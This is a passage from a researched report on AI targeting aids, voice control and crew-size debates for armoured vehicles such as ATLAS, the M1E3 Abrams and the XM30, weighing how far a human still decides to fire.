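Russell objected that the Army could easily eliminate the approval step, and the engagement sequence shows how. Software already finds the object, aims the gun and chooses the ammunition. To replace the gunner, the Army would need a program to pick a picture from the list and something like a small motor to operate the firing switch. Russell therefore called the system "lethal autonomy in all but name".

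The engineers replied partly by pointing to the Army's intentions. Reago said he had talked to almost all of the Army's senior leaders in 30 years of working on target recognition, and none had ever suggested removing the human. McCarthy, the Army undersecretary, said a human should stay because only a human can understand the context of a shot. These assurances may well have been sincere, but they can't bind whoever leads the Army in twenty years.

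Reago also argued that ATLAS involves the soldier at several points, not just at the final button press. This answers Russell better, because there is more than one step to remove. But most of the soldier's opportunities to intervene are optional, so a program could skip them. The planned ranking program would also take over the main choice the gunner has to make before firing. Once software has ranked the objects, selecting the top one automatically is trivial.

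Making the resulting weapon useful would be harder. Where few objects are hostile, even good software can give more false alarms than correct alerts, so a gun that fired at every alert could shoot mostly at harmless things. An army that cared at all about civilians or its own troops couldn't use it. At present, the software's mistakes are probably a stronger reason to keep the gunner than the need for someone to operate the firing switch.

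This reason is weakest in the heaviest fighting. When half of the objects in view are hostile, nearly all of the same software's alerts are correct, and a commander who is losing might accept the few mistakes. Seconds also matter most in such a battle, and Breaking Defense pointed out that ATLAS would be even faster without a gunner. It expected the Army to keep the gunner unless U.S. policy changed.

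Russell's phrase still goes too far as a description of the prototype. As long as a soldier has to fire, the soldier can notice that the warm shape is a barn and decide not to shoot. But Russell is right that an army that bought ATLAS would already own nearly all the parts of an autonomous weapon, and could complete one quickly and without much public notice.

### Three targets in the time of one

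The best-known claim about ATLAS, that it lets a crew engage three targets in the time normally needed for one, comes from a promotional video the Army showed reporters at Aberdeen. *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)* (Thompson, 2020) makes the same claim in text accompanying the Army's two-and-a-half-minute film, but gives no data and describes no test. Officials at Aberdeen declined to tell C4ISRNET how much faster ATLAS was than an ordinary crew. Dawne Deaver, who led the project at the sensor laboratory, said only that crews could engage "multiple targets" in the time needed for one.

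The number also matches the threefold speed the Army asked for in its 2019 request to industry. The claim in the video may therefore be a design goal later presented as a result, though the Army may also have measured the speed and not released the data.

ATLAS could plausibly increase speed somewhat. It searches continuously, so the next picture may be ready when the gunner finishes with the last one, and the gunner doesn't have to turn the turret or set the ammunition by hand. But automation doesn't shorten the time a person needs to judge what they are looking at. Suppose a good crew takes 12 seconds per target without ATLAS. Handling three targets in that time allows four seconds for each. If the turret needs two seconds to turn, the gunner has two seconds to touch the picture, study the object, decide whether it is hostile and fire. A gunner who takes longer to decide, as one often should,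 won't reach the advertised speed.

The Army collected figures on how soldiers performed with the system. Between August and late October 2020, 44 soldiers tried it, most of them in a simulator. Those in the simulator wore virtual reality headsets that showed a gunner's station, and had a copy of the real touchscreen and a 3D-printed copy of the controller in front of them, according to C4ISRNET's *Mixed-reality systems can bring soldier feedback into development earlier than ever before* (2020). The simulator didn't run the ATLAS algorithm. The researchers decided what the simulated software would detect, and gave soldiers perfect data in some runs and less accurate data in others.

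This was a sensible way to study how people react to good and bad alerts, since the researchers always knew which alerts were wrong. It couldn't show how often the real software would be wrong. The article gives no scores from these trials, so the trials don't support the threefold claim either.

### What became of ATLAS

In October 2020, the Army planned to fire live ammunition from the gun within about a month. Richard Nabors, an official at the sensor laboratory, said a decision on the programme's future could come "very shortly" after that.

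Work on ATLAS continued. In 2021, soldiers tried the function that returns them to their previous view, and in November 2022 the system appeared on an Abrams tank in California during Project Convergence, a five-week Army technology experiment. The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* identified a boxy sensor on a rotating base behind the main gun. The tank also had what looked like an air conditioner on the back, probably for the computers. If so, the computers running the software still needed more cooling than an ordinary tank provides.

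The crews in California were fighting a mock battle with lasers instead of ammunition. According to the Army's photo caption in DVIDS's *Project Convergence 2022* (2023), ATLAS helped acquire, track and report targets. The caption doesn't mention aiming the gun.

This seems to be the last public record of ATLAS in use. The Army doesn't appear to have announced that it would buy the system, move it to another programme or cancel it. Military research projects often end without an announcement, and parts of them are often carried on under other names.

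The functions have survived. The Army wants the XM30 to have AI target recognition and advanced fire control from the start, according to Popular Science. The vehicle's two-person crew, 50 mm gun and remote turret closely resemble what the Army was trying out at Aberdeen. BAE Systems has been preparing its own target recognition software for Bradleys, Breaking Defense reported. The Army has also asked industry for target recognition that soldiers can help adapt and that tracks air and ground threats across several cameras, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. It isn't clear whether any of this software descends from ATLAS.

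### Giving orders by voice

ATLAS required the gunner to take a hand off the controls and touch a screen. A newer proposal would let crews speak instead. On 7 October 2026, General Dynamics Land Systems and the software company Primordial Labs announced that they would bring Anura, Primordial's voice interface, to vehicles such as the Abrams.

Anura turns an ordinary sentence into a command for a particular device. Chip.pl's *Cześć Abrams, rozwal wrogi czołg* (2026) gives the example of telling a robot to follow vehicle number seven from the south-east and stay 50 metres away. The software has to identify the action (follow), the vehicle, the direction and the distance, then send them to the robot in a form it can use. The soldier doesn't have to enter them in a menu.

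Lee Ritholtz, Primordial's chief executive, told Military Times (*Voice controlled drones a military game changer, Primordial Labs says*, 2025) that older voice systems made people memorise set phrases, which he thought was doomed to fail. Primordial's Anura is supposed to understand the same order in many wordings. It only matches what someone has said to an action and, unlike a chatbot, doesn't compose text, according to the Czech website Volný, which cites a Breaking Defense interview with Primordial's founder. The software runs on a computer in the vehicle, so it keeps working when the enemy jams communications.

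Accepting free wording makes the system easier to learn but also makes it more likely to misinterpret orders. Tanks are loud and shake, and people under fire don't speak clearly. New Atlas' *If I could talk to the Main Battle Tank* expects that crews will need helmet microphones like those of helicopter pilots. Volný reports that in an earlier demonstration, Anura sounded a warning when an order was unintelligible and did not act on it. That is the right response, but an order mistaken for another valid one is more dangerous because it triggers no warning. For example, the software could register "fifteen metres" as "fifty". Reading the order back would catch this error but take up some of the time that speaking saved.

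Someone other than the operator might also give the orders. Volný notes that researchers have made voice systems accept commands sent by ultrasound or light, and that Primordial hasn't said how Anura would resist such attacks.

The choice of functions the crew may control by voice matters even more than how accurately the software recognises speech. The General Dynamics Land Systems announcement lists "sensors, displays, communications and uncrewed systems". Volný reports that the companies deliberately excluded fire control, because they can't check and certify its safety as readily as that of the permitted functions. Anura therefore can't carry out an order to shoot.

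The companies' announcement doesn't confirm the exclusion. It introduces its list with "such as", which leaves room for other functions, and it doesn't mention fire control. A General Dynamics executive says in it that voice control will help smaller crews achieve "greater lethality", but that could simply mean they will have more time for fighting. Nobody has announced the capability described in Chip.pl's headline, which translates roughly as "Hi Abrams, smash the enemy tank". The exclusion is plausible, and Volný gives a specific reason for it, but the report is second-hand, and a buyer should want the exclusion confirmed in writing.

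Even a firm exclusion would leave awkward cases. Volný gives turning a camera to the north-east as an example of a permitted order, but in ATLAS a gunner who wanted the best view of an object had to turn the gun as well. If Anura could move a sight linked to the gun in this way, it would also be aiming the weapon, and the exclusion would cover only firing. Primordial has also had an Army contract to develop voice control for small drones launched from vehicles. If one of them carried a warhead, an order to fly it to a certain place could amount to an attack without anyone using the vehicle's fire control.

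A competitor, the Australian start-up Breaker Industries, is adapting a voice interface for the Boxer, a wheeled armoured vehicle, mainly so that commanders can direct drones. Its co-founder Michael Irwin told Defense News (*New human-machine interface will help Boxer punch above its weight*, 2026) that a crew might one day ask the turret to watch a particular sector. He called this "technically feasible" and said that the barriers were cultural. If Volný is right about Anura, its makers also see a technical barrier, at least for firing, because they don't know how to prove that a spoken order to shoot is safe.

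Crews won't be using Anura in battle for a while. Neither the XM30 prototypes nor the next Abrams prototypes have it, according to Volný. Sky News Arabia's *الدبابات تسمع وتنفذ.. تقنية جديدة تغير ساحة القتال* reports that Jeff Norman of General Dynamics told Axios it would come with later upgrades, as the company learned from soldiers' reactions. Most of the trials have been with drones, where a misunderstood order is usually less serious than in a crewed tank.

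### Weapons that fire without approval

Active protection systems are an exception to the above, because no one approves each shot. The crew decides beforehand, by switching the system on. A sensor on the vehicle then detects an incoming rocket or missile, a computer works out whether it will hit, and a launcher fires at it shortly before it arrives.

The crew often has too little time to decide whether to fire an interceptor at an incoming rocket. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres per second hits the tank after 0.4 seconds. People need roughly a quarter of a second just to press a button when they see a signal they are expecting. That leaves about 0.15 seconds to recognise the rocket, decide what to do and let the interceptor reach it.

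A missile flying at the same speed from the wood two kilometres away would take eight seconds to arrive. A crew member could approve an interception in that time if they noticed the missile at once and weren't busy with something else. But a person can't fire the launcher by hand at exactly the right moment, and if the system waited for approval, the tank would be lost whenever the crew was slow.

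The decision is also much easier to automate than the one ATLAS leaves to the gunner. Before shooting at the warm shape, the crew has to know whose vehicle it is and what it is doing there. An object flying straight at the tank at 250 metres per second is dangerous whoever fired it, and very few harmless things behave like that. The system also aims at a munition, not a person.

An interceptor can still hurt soldiers on foot or civilians nearby. It may scatter fragments, and the incoming warhead may explode in the air or break up. Designers can reduce the danger by using a narrow burst instead of a large explosive charge, but debris from the rocket will still fall. A false alarm would endanger the same people for no benefit.

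The crew can't stop a particular shot when someone is standing too close, but they can keep the infantry at a distance or switch the system off when people are near. Both choices are difficult because a crew with its hatches shut needs infantry nearby to deal with attackers it can't see, and those attackers may well be carrying the rockets the system is meant to stop.

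## Which vehicles have it, and what has been shown to work?

Active protection has the best combat record of any automation in armoured vehicles. Israel's Merkava tanks have used one such system, Trophy, in battle since 2011. Automatic tracking is also in routine service. Software that finds and labels targets for a tank crew is much less established. The U.S. Army and several companies have demonstrated it, but no army seems to have published how often it is right in battle.

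The table lists the status of each vehicle or demonstrator as a whole. Even years of combat use can reveal little about one piece of a tank's software.

| Vehicle or system | Aid | Human role claimed | Status | Date | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XM30 (US) | Target recognition wanted; fit on prototypes undisclosed | None published | Prototypes delivered, troop trials about to start | October 2026 | Congressional researchers, companies |
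| M1E3 Abrams (US) | Unspecified "autonomy" | None published | Early prototype delivered, troop trials due | October 2026 | Army officials, press |
| Abrams with ATLAS (US) | Finds, tracks and reports targets | Soldier fires | Demonstrated | November 2022 | Army, press |
| AbramsX (US) | Warns of threats, ranks targets | None published | Company demonstrator, abandoned | October 2022 | Congressional researchers, press |
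| Ajax (UK) | Detects and tracks objects | Crew identifies and fires | Delivered, training halted | November 2025 | Ministry, company |
| Challenger 3 (UK) | Detects and tracks objects | Crew identifies and fires | Prototype trials | From 2024 | Ministry, companies |
| Boxer with voice control | Passes spoken orders to drones | Commander gives the orders | In development | 2026 | Company |
| Carmel (Israel) | Helps two people drive and fight | Crew fires | Demonstrated | August 2019 | Ministry |
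| Rafael cockpit (Israel) | Recommends targets and weapons | Crew readies weapons and fires | Simulator | 2019 | Company demonstration |
| Merkava Barak (Israel) | Helps the crew see and find targets | Crew fires | In service | From 2023 | Ministry |
| T-90M (Russia) | Tracks a chosen target | Gunner chooses and fires | Used in combat | From 2022 | Manufacturer, battlefield footage |
| T-14 (Russia) | Said to find and track targets | Crew fires | Brief combat use claimed | 2023 | State media |

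### Do soldiers already have the M1E3?

Reports conflict on whether the M1E3, the next version of the Abrams, has reached troops yet. The Army has had an early prototype since December 2025, but in early October 2026 the first platoon due to receive the tank was still waiting for it.

General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, confirmed the first delivery that December and promised a platoon of the tanks for 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Army To Begin Testing M1E3 Abrams This Summer*. The confusion probably started a few weeks later, when White and Nieberg (2026) wrote in *These are the first photos of the Army’s M1E3 Abrams prototype* that the tank "is now or soon will be" in soldiers' hands. But the Army official they had spoken to said only that hands-on testing with soldiers would start soon.

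That testing fell behind the schedule the Army had suggested. In the spring its acquisition chief, Brent Ingraham, expected selected units to test prototypes from summer into early autumn. In April the commander of the 1st Cavalry Division at Fort Hood, Texas, expected them by the autumn, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. By 4 October, four prototypes were due at Fort Hood late in the year, according to InternetUA's *Армія США показала танк майбутнього M1E3 Abrams у дії* (2026). The same article reports that Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, had tried one and shared photographs of live firing. Although this wasn't a troop trial, it shows that at least one of the tanks works well enough for a senior official to try it.

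December 2026 is therefore about right for the handover to a unit, but a year too late for the first delivery to the Army. The date also fits the original plan reported in *Next-gen tank to reach soldiers for testing by end of 2026* (Seck, 2025).

### What the M1E3's "AI" refers to

The Army has said little about what software will help the M1E3's crew. It has not published the tank's requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's M-1E3 Abrams Tank Modernization Program* (2026). The Army's announcement, *US Army unveils early Abrams prototype at North American International Auto Show* (John, 2026), describes "AI-powered digital engineering tools" as central to the tank. Those sound like tools for the engineers who design and update it, and they wouldn't help a gunner identify targets. George said that Anduril and Applied Intuition were developing an "autonomy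 capability", but in Defense Daily's account he doesn't explain whether this means driving, targeting or something else.

The AbramsX tank, a technology demonstrator that General Dynamics Land Systems unveiled in October 2022, reportedly had software to warn the crew of distant threats and decide which to fire at first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s M-1E3 Abrams Tank Modernization Program* (2025). White and Nieberg describe AbramsX as abandoned. Some of its software may survive in the M1E3, but the Army hasn't announced this.

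The M1E3 has a crew of three, who sit in the hull below an unmanned turret, and a mechanical loader replaces the fourth, according to Portfolio's *Radikális fogyókúrára fogták az Egyesült Államok legendás harckocsiját* (2026). Soviet tanks replaced the human loader the same way in the 1960s without any AI, so the M1E3's smaller crew isn't evidence of an AI crewmember either.

### The XM30 depends more on its software

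The XM30 has a crew of two instead of the Bradley's three. Both competing designs put the commander and driver side by side, according to The Vanguard USA's *XM30 Bradley replacement prototypes reach Army testers*. Neither has a separate gunner's seat, so the two soldiers and the software must share the gunner's work.

Little is public about the software. Shephard Media's *AUSA 2026* (2026) reports that both companies said little about specifications at the Army's big trade show in October. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle* (2026) covers the gun, the hybrid engine and the open software architecture, but mentions no AI aid for the crew.

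In 2025 the Army was still looking for such aids. It asked industry for "crew reduction enablers", Military & Aerospace Electronics reported, including control stations that can change roles and algorithms that move tasks from a busy crew member to one with time to spare. Companies had until 8 June to reply. That same month, the Army reportedly approved the XM30 for its next phase of development, after both competitors had completed their critical design reviews, which settle a vehicle's basic design. The Army may have wanted the replies for later upgrades. The XM30's architecture should make it fairly easy to add software to a finished vehicle, but a two-person crew would have to work without the software until it was added.

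By mid-October 2026, XM30 prototypes had been delivered and were close to troop trials. General Dynamics delivered its first, the Wolf, at the end of August, and American Rheinmetall delivered the Lynx on 1 September. Rheinmetall's Chris Haag said "Now it's in soldiers' hands" in Military Times' *The Lynx XM30 is making its case* (2026), but he would confirm only that soldiers had the vehicle and could at least get in and turn it on. General Dynamics said in Defense Daily's *GD To Deliver All XM30 Prototypes By Late November* that three Wolves were at Fort Hood and that it expected the Army to let soldiers operate them in late November or December, once safety checks were complete.

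In those trials, soldiers will fight mock battles against each other and test the fire control on a live range. The Army had planned to take the vehicles to its National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, in spring 2027. But according to The Vanguard USA's summary of *Test Plans Change, Small Distinctions Emerge Between XM30 Bradley Replacement Prototypes* (Tegler, 2026), both companies now expect the XM30 trials to stay at Fort Hood and finish in February or March. The Congressional Research Service still gave the older plan three days later, but the companies are probably better informed because they have to deliver the vehicles.

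Mock battles would test target recognition much better than the wrecks at Fort Carson did. But the published plans cover firepower, mobility and soldiers' feedback on the design, and don't mention counting false alarms or misses. Without those counts, the Army could learn that crews like the display but not whether its alerts are accurate.

The Army expects to choose between the two vehicles in late spring or June 2027, though it may choose neither. In February 2026 two of its leaders withheld final sign-off on the programme's next stage, reportedly to leave room for a major rework. Both have since left, and their successors may want something else.

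### British vehicles

Britain's Ajax has the detection and tracking software that Thales built without machine learning. The software is a modest aid because the crew still has to identify what it detects, but it is much closer to everyday use than the American prototypes. The Ministry of Defence declared the first Ajax unit ready for operations in November 2025. Later that month it halted training with the vehicle after about 30 soldiers reported symptoms linked to noise and vibration. The software didn't cause the symptoms, but crews can learn little about using it while training is halted.

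Challenger 3, a rebuilt version of Britain's existing tank, is also due to get automatic detection and tracking. Prototypes began firing trials in 2024. The tank keeps its crew of four, so the software only has to help them.

The Boxer is at an earlier stage, because Breaker Industries is still adapting its voice interface for the vehicle. Many Boxers are in service with several armies, so it is easy to assume wrongly that those armies already use the interface.

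### Israel and Singapore

Israel made the most direct public attempt at a two-person fighting vehicle. In August 2019 its defence ministry showed the results of the Carmel programme, in which Elbit, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries had each built a demonstrator that two soldiers could drive and fight with the hatches shut. The companies installed their equipment in old armoured carriers and operated the vehicles in front of officials. This went further than a trade-show simulator because the vehicles moved over real ground, but the ministry and companies had prepared for the demonstration, and it involved no enemy or sleep-deprived crew.

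Rafael took a simulator of its two-person cockpit to an American trade show the same year. It surrounds the crew with a 360-degree view from outside cameras. The software recommends targets and a weapon for each, while the crew readies the weapons and decides whether to fire, according to Breaking Defense's *Rafael’s Simulator Uses AI To Help Crews See the Battlefield*. Like the ATLAS simulator, it can show how a crew handles the display, but not how often real recognition software would make mistakes.

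The Israeli army began receiving the Merkava Barak in 2023. The tank adds all-round cameras, touchscreens, a helmet display that lets the commander see "through" the armour, and software to help find targets. It keeps the usual crew of four, whereas Carmel explored using a smaller crew. Introducing the aids before reducing the crew may be wiser, since a full crew can find out where the software fails before anybody has to depend on it.

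In 2019, Singapore's army introduced the Hunter, an armoured vehicle designed to let its crew fight from screens with the hatches closed. Its manufacturer, ST Engineering, has since promoted an AI cockpit for armoured vehicles. The Hunter is good evidence that an army will accept a digital, closed cockpit, but it is not evidence for the newer AI functions. Until an army reports how its crews used those functions, the only support for them is the company's promotion.

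### Russian claims, and a Chinese parade

Russia's T-14 resembles the vehicles these programmes aim to produce, with an unmanned turret and a crew of three in a protected compartment in the hull. Russian officials and state media have also said that it finds and tracks targets automatically. Russia first showed the tank in public in 2015 but has never fielded it in large numbers. State media reported in 2023 that T-14s had fired on Ukrainian positions, but there has been no convincing independent confirmation. In 2024, the head of Rostec, the state company that owns the manufacturer, said that the tank was too expensive for the war.

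The T-90M is a less ambitious design but much better documented. Russia has used it in Ukraine since 2022, and footage shows it fighting and burning. Once the gunner has picked a target, the automatic tracker keeps the aim on it. This makes it easier to shoot at a moving vehicle, but the gunner still has to find the target and decide what it is. Articles that credit the T-90M with AI often fail to distinguish tracking a target from finding and identifying one.

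China showed a new tank with an unmanned turret, the Type 100, at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Outsiders could see that it drives, but they can't tell from a parade what its software does or how much the crew has to do for itself.

### Who promises that a human will decide?

Almost everyone involved says that a person will make the decision to fire, but some of these promises have more backing than others. An army can require human control and reject a vehicle that lacks it. Engineers can describe a design, which an inspector can check. A salesperson can make the same promise without a requirement or a design to support it.

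Among the American systems, ATLAS has the strongest public evidence. The Army stated its intention in a reworded request to industry, and its engineers have described the design of the firing switch, but the Army hasn't published a test that would confirm either. Rafael's promise rests on a demonstration at its stand, on a simulator with no weapon to fire. Thales says it doesn't aim to replace operators, but this is its product strategy and wouldn't bind a customer who wanted to go further.

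There doesn't appear to be a published requirement for what a person must do before firing when using target recognition on the M1E3 or XM30, though one may well exist in unpublished Army documents. The Congressional Research Service says the XM30 is meant to be capable of remote operation with nobody inside. A remote operator can still make every decision to fire, but only while the radio link works. The Army would need to decide in advance what the gun does if an enemy jams the link.

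### What Gaza and Ukraine show

Trophy's record in Gaza is strong evidence that active protection works, but it isn't evidence about target recognition, which is a much harder task.

Barak tanks have reportedly fought in Gaza too, but reports of their success are mostly evidence about the whole tank, including its armour, gun and trained crew. If a crew destroyed a missile team in a ruined building, for example, an investigator could credit the software only after learning whether it had alerted the crew before they noticed anything, and how many harmless doorways it had marked the same day. The army may have recordings that would show this, but it hasn't released such figures.

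Much of the public argument about AI in Gaza is about Lavender and the Gospel, which are not vehicle software. They helped intelligence staff draw up lists of people and buildings to attack. The staff worked away from the fighting and used surveillance data, whereas a tank gunner looks at a live picture and may have seconds to act. Accounts of staff approving names after a very brief check are a reason to worry about automation bias in any system, but they aren't evidence of how often a tank's software wrongly identifies an object as a tank.

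In Ukraine, the best-known use of image recognition is in small attack drones. Some can lock onto a vehicle that the operator has chosen and keep flying at it after jamming cuts the radio link. This is closer to the tracker in a T-90M than to a virtual crewmember. Mistakes are also more serious for a tank crew, because firing at a bush by mistake gives away the tank's position, whereas a drone's owners lose only a few hundred dollars. The 31 Abrams tanks that the United States gave Ukraine in 2023 were older ones, and there is no evidence that they carried ATLAS.

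The war in Ukraine has most clearly influenced the protection of the American vehicles. When the Army started the M1E3 in 2023, Major General Glenn Dean, then in charge of its ground combat vehicles, said the war had shown a "critical need" for protection built in from the start. Three years later, the Congressional Research Service still couldn't say whether the XM30 would have its own defence against drones.

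## Can two people and software do the work of three or four?

Both XM30 designs have a crew of two because the U.S. Army demanded it in the draft requirements for the Bradley's successor that it sent companies in July 2020. The Army's first attempt, in March 2019, had asked for a combination of weight and armour that no company could achieve, but it hadn't required so small a crew. General Dynamics, the only company to deliver a prototype by the 2019 deadline, had built it for three people, with the option of reducing the crew to two as automation improved, Breaking Defense reported.

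Brigadier General Coffman told the publication that field tests and computer models had convinced the Army that two-soldier crews could steer around obstacles, watch for threats and engage targets without being overloaded. An industry source said two people would be "overwhelmed with decision making, no matter how much AI is added". A source, possibly the same one, called the requirement high-risk but achievable with enough time and money.

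Coffman was talking about tasks and the industry source about decisions. Software can take over a good deal of steering and searching, but a person still has to decide which way to go around a wood, what to tell the platoon about a heat signature, and whether to fire at it. The two-person crew of General Dynamics' Wolf consists of a driver and a combined commander and gunner, according to Portal Obronny's *General Dynamics prezentuje Wolf XM30* (2026). The dispute is mostly about whether one person can be both commander and gunner.

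Coffman's partial answer was that the vehicle would fight alongside others in its unit that shared what they had found, so the crew wouldn't have to find everything itself. That should reduce the searching, though the crew would also have to read each shared report.

The Army was also impressed that two soldiers could operate a robotic vehicle by remote control. Perhaps two people could also fight a vehicle from inside it, but they would have more to do because they would have to look after themselves. The remote operators sat in the back of another vehicle, which somebody else was driving and guarding.

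### Adding up a crew's workload

The Army can't observe how a crew copes in a vehicle that hasn't been built, so it simulates the crew on a computer with IMPRINT, the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool. Mitchell and Samms, in *Predicting the Consequences of Workload Management Strategies with Human Performance Modeling*, explain how modellers at the Army Research Laboratory use it.

The modellers divide a mission into functions, such as driving, and each function into tasks, such as holding a steady speed. They score each task for its demands on seven resources: vision, hearing, thinking, fine hand movement, larger body movement, touch and speech. The underlying theory is that people have a limited supply of each resource and that simultaneous tasks compete for it. Whenever a simulated crew member starts a new task, IMPRINT adds up the scores for everything that person is doing.

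As an invented example, suppose studying the thermal picture scores 6 for vision and 5 for thinking, while answering the radio scores 4 for hearing, 5 for thinking and 2 for speech. Each task totals 11. If the gunner studies the picture while the commander answers the radio, each person's total is 11, but one person doing both at once has a total of 22.

The modellers also set a threshold for the total. Above it, the simulated crew member copes as a real one might, by dropping a current task, ignoring the new one or doing them one after the other. The modellers can then see which tasks are missed or delayed, such as a radio call that goes unanswered while an enemy tank moves.

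*Use of Crew Augmentation Techniques to Reduce Combat Crew Size* reports that a study for the Future Combat System used IMPRINT to show that a crew member with two separate sets of tasks quickly became overloaded without technology to help. This is good evidence that a smaller crew needs aids, but it doesn't establish which aids would be enough.

### Where overload begins

Whether a crew member counts as overloaded depends heavily on the threshold, and researchers disagree on where to set it. The laboratory's modellers used 60 in a 2003 project and 40 in one from 2005, so a crew member who scores 50 would be overloaded only by the 2005 standard.

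Mitchell and Samms point out that a tank driver's workload score might reach 200 while the loader's never goes above 60. With a threshold of 40, both would count as overloaded in the tank the Army already has, which real crews manage to operate. The driver's score may be 200 when the tank is moving but only 31 when it has stopped and the driver is just looking for threats, so the average of 115.5 describes neither situation.

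Mitchell and Samms say that projects using the older thresholds led to changes in the Army's requirements, and that experiments with people reproduced the results. But the modellers found a single number hard to defend to the engineers whose designs they wanted to change.

They therefore replaced it with a comparison. In 2009 they modelled an existing tank on a mission to find and attack an enemy, and divided the mission into four parts: preparing, moving, fighting, and pulling back to a defensive position. They used each crew member's highest and average scores in each part as that person's thresholds. Then they modelled the mission again with a driver's aid and a new display for the loader. If a score stayed the same or fell, they recommended further tests of the equipment. If it rose, they recommended checking whether the crew performed well enough to make up for the increase.

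This works well for adding a display to an existing seat, but it is harder to apply to a two-person crew. An existing Bradley has a commander and a gunner, and neither does the combined job, so the modellers have no obvious baseline. They could use the higher of the two people's scores, but engineers could dispute that choice too.

The result also depends on what the modellers assume about the software. If they assume that target recognition removes the task of searching, the gunner's workload score drops. But a gunner who gets 49 false alarms along with 19 correct alerts has replaced some of the searching with checking alerts, and the model includes that work only if somebody enters it.

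### The Israeli experiments

The most direct public comparison of a two-person crew with a larger one comes from the Israeli army's battle laboratory. *Future Combat Vehicle (FCV)* (Minkov, Brickner and colleagues, 2013) describes two simulator experiments that compared a proposed two-person vehicle with a four-person tank.

The two-person crew consisted of a commander and a "warrior", who sat side by side in the hull with the hatches closed. Each had the same controls and five screens that together showed 150 degrees of the outside world. Software detected objects and marked them on the screens, but the crew had to identify them. Touching an object on a screen pointed the sight at it. By default, the warrior drove and the commander handled the radio, the targets and the threats, but commanders could divide the work differently. Some gave nearby targets to the warrior and kept the distant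 ones, and some crews let whoever spotted a target deal with it.

Four crews of experienced tank soldiers took part, two in each experiment. Each experiment lasted five days, with the first two for training. Every crew carried out the same kinds of mission in both vehicles, and the researchers varied the order so that practice wouldn't favour either one. The missions took place in towns, countryside and open ground. Crews had to navigate, choose a safe route, and find and destroy targets without being hit.

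In the first experiment each vehicle operated alone, and there was no significant difference in performance. Crews in both vehicles had trouble keeping track of the situation when more than two things happened at once, and they needed radio messages repeated several times. The two-person crews also hit nearby obstacles they couldn't see, and sometimes misjudged a slope and rolled over.

"No significant difference" is weak evidence here, because with only two crews, chance could easily hide a considerable gap between the vehicles. Readers also can't judge the size of any gap, because the researchers removed the figures for security reasons.

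For the second experiment, the researchers added an overhead view of the vehicle and a warning of dangerous slopes, which ended the collisions and rollovers. They also made the commander a platoon leader, in charge of a second vehicle as well as their own. This time the four-person tank did much better. Crews destroyed an average of 43 per cent of the targets when the commander led from the tank and 27 per cent when the commander led from the two-person vehicle.

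An experienced officer's or specialist's view of what went wrong is often more useful than an average from two crews. The expert who watched these runs saw a clear pattern of commanders neglecting the platoon when they were busy with their own vehicle, and the vehicle when they attended to the platoon. The industry source predicted the same problem seven years later. But Minkov and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between 43 and 27 per cent, and one commander who adapted poorly to the new vehicle could account for much of it.

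Other features of the experiments could have biased the comparison in either direction. The soldiers already knew how to work in an ordinary tank but had only two days to learn the new vehicle, which probably lowered their scores in it. But the simulated software detected targets reliably, and the researchers admit that some of the technology they simulated wasn't mature. The simulator also stood still, so nobody had to use a touchscreen in a vehicle bouncing over rough ground. The researchers count only eight participants in their four crews, so it is unclear who filled the other two positions in the four-person tank.

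Tank commanders often have to lead other vehicles too. In 1994, eight of the fourteen tanks in an American tank company belonged to leaders of some kind, according to *The Impact of the Human Dimension on a Three-Man-Crew Tank*, a study by Tibbetts, an Army major. An American platoon leader directs three other tanks, whereas the Israeli commanders directed one.

Minkov and colleagues suggested giving leaders either more automation or a third crew member, and proposed testing a three-person station for command vehicles. Both ideas are worth testing. But if an army needed the third seat in more than half of its vehicles, it would lose much of the savings in size and weight that led it to choose a crew of two.

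### Two-person crews at Fort Carson

When Coffman defended the two-person crew in July 2020, he said soldiers were testing it "as we speak" at Fort Carson. The trial used two modified Bradleys, each with a two-person crew instead of the usual three. Four more soldiers in the back of each Bradley operated two robotic vehicles. The soldiers spent two weeks learning the systems, a week firing live ammunition and two weeks on tactical exercises, according to DVIDS's *Fort Carson Soldiers Complete Phase I of Next Generation Combat Vehicle Testing*.

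The soldiers started in early July and can barely have finished learning the systems when the Army released its draft requirement on the 17th. The evidence that convinced the Army must therefore have come mostly from earlier tests and models. *3rd virtual experiment informs future manned-unmanned teaming missions* (Aliotta, 2019) reports that thirty soldiers had commented on crew arrangements after five days of simulated battles the previous year, but gives no results.

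The Fort Carson trial provided some support for Coffman. Sergeant Scott Conklin, one of the scouts who took part, said that two soldiers had more work than three but could handle it. He also complained about the "frenetic pace" of working with the all-round cameras. DVIDS's account makes this sound like a problem for the two-person crew, but the U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* links it to operating the robots. Conklin is only one soldier, and the trial lasted only a few weeks.

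The gunnery scores don't show whether a two-person crew can fight its own vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) lists four scores of 685, 684, 600 and 299 out of a possible 700. These scores belong to the pairs of soldiers who operated the robots from the back. The two-person crews in front had little to do with the robots' driving or weapons during the shooting.

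Only four soldiers served in the two-person crews, and Brewer and colleagues describe no three-person crew doing the same missions for comparison. Soldiers across the trial also did many tasks by hand, partly because the systems were new and unreliable and the soldiers didn't trust them much. To that extent, the Fort Carson trial tested two-person crews without the software that was supposed to make two people enough, though the crews coped anyway. According to *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* (Aliotta, 2022), the Army concluded that a two-person crew can "shoot, move, and communicate", but that technology has to reduce the mental burden during long operations.

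The Army had planned a better comparison. Its engineers' slides from August 2018 describe a 30-day experiment at Fort Stewart, Georgia, with ordinary three-person crews, three-person crews in a modified vehicle, and two-person crews. All would drive, shoot and carry out tactical exercises. The second group is especially useful because it separates the effect of better equipment from that of losing a person. The Army doesn't appear to have published the results. The experiment may be among the field tests that convinced Coffman, and its results would be more informative than anything the Army has released from Fort Carson.

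A second trial, at Fort Hood in 2022, used six control vehicles, twelve robots and soldiers from another regiment playing the enemy. It was mainly meant to help the Army decide about the robots, and the public accounts don't compare two-person crews with larger ones.

### Attempts to measure the burden in 2026

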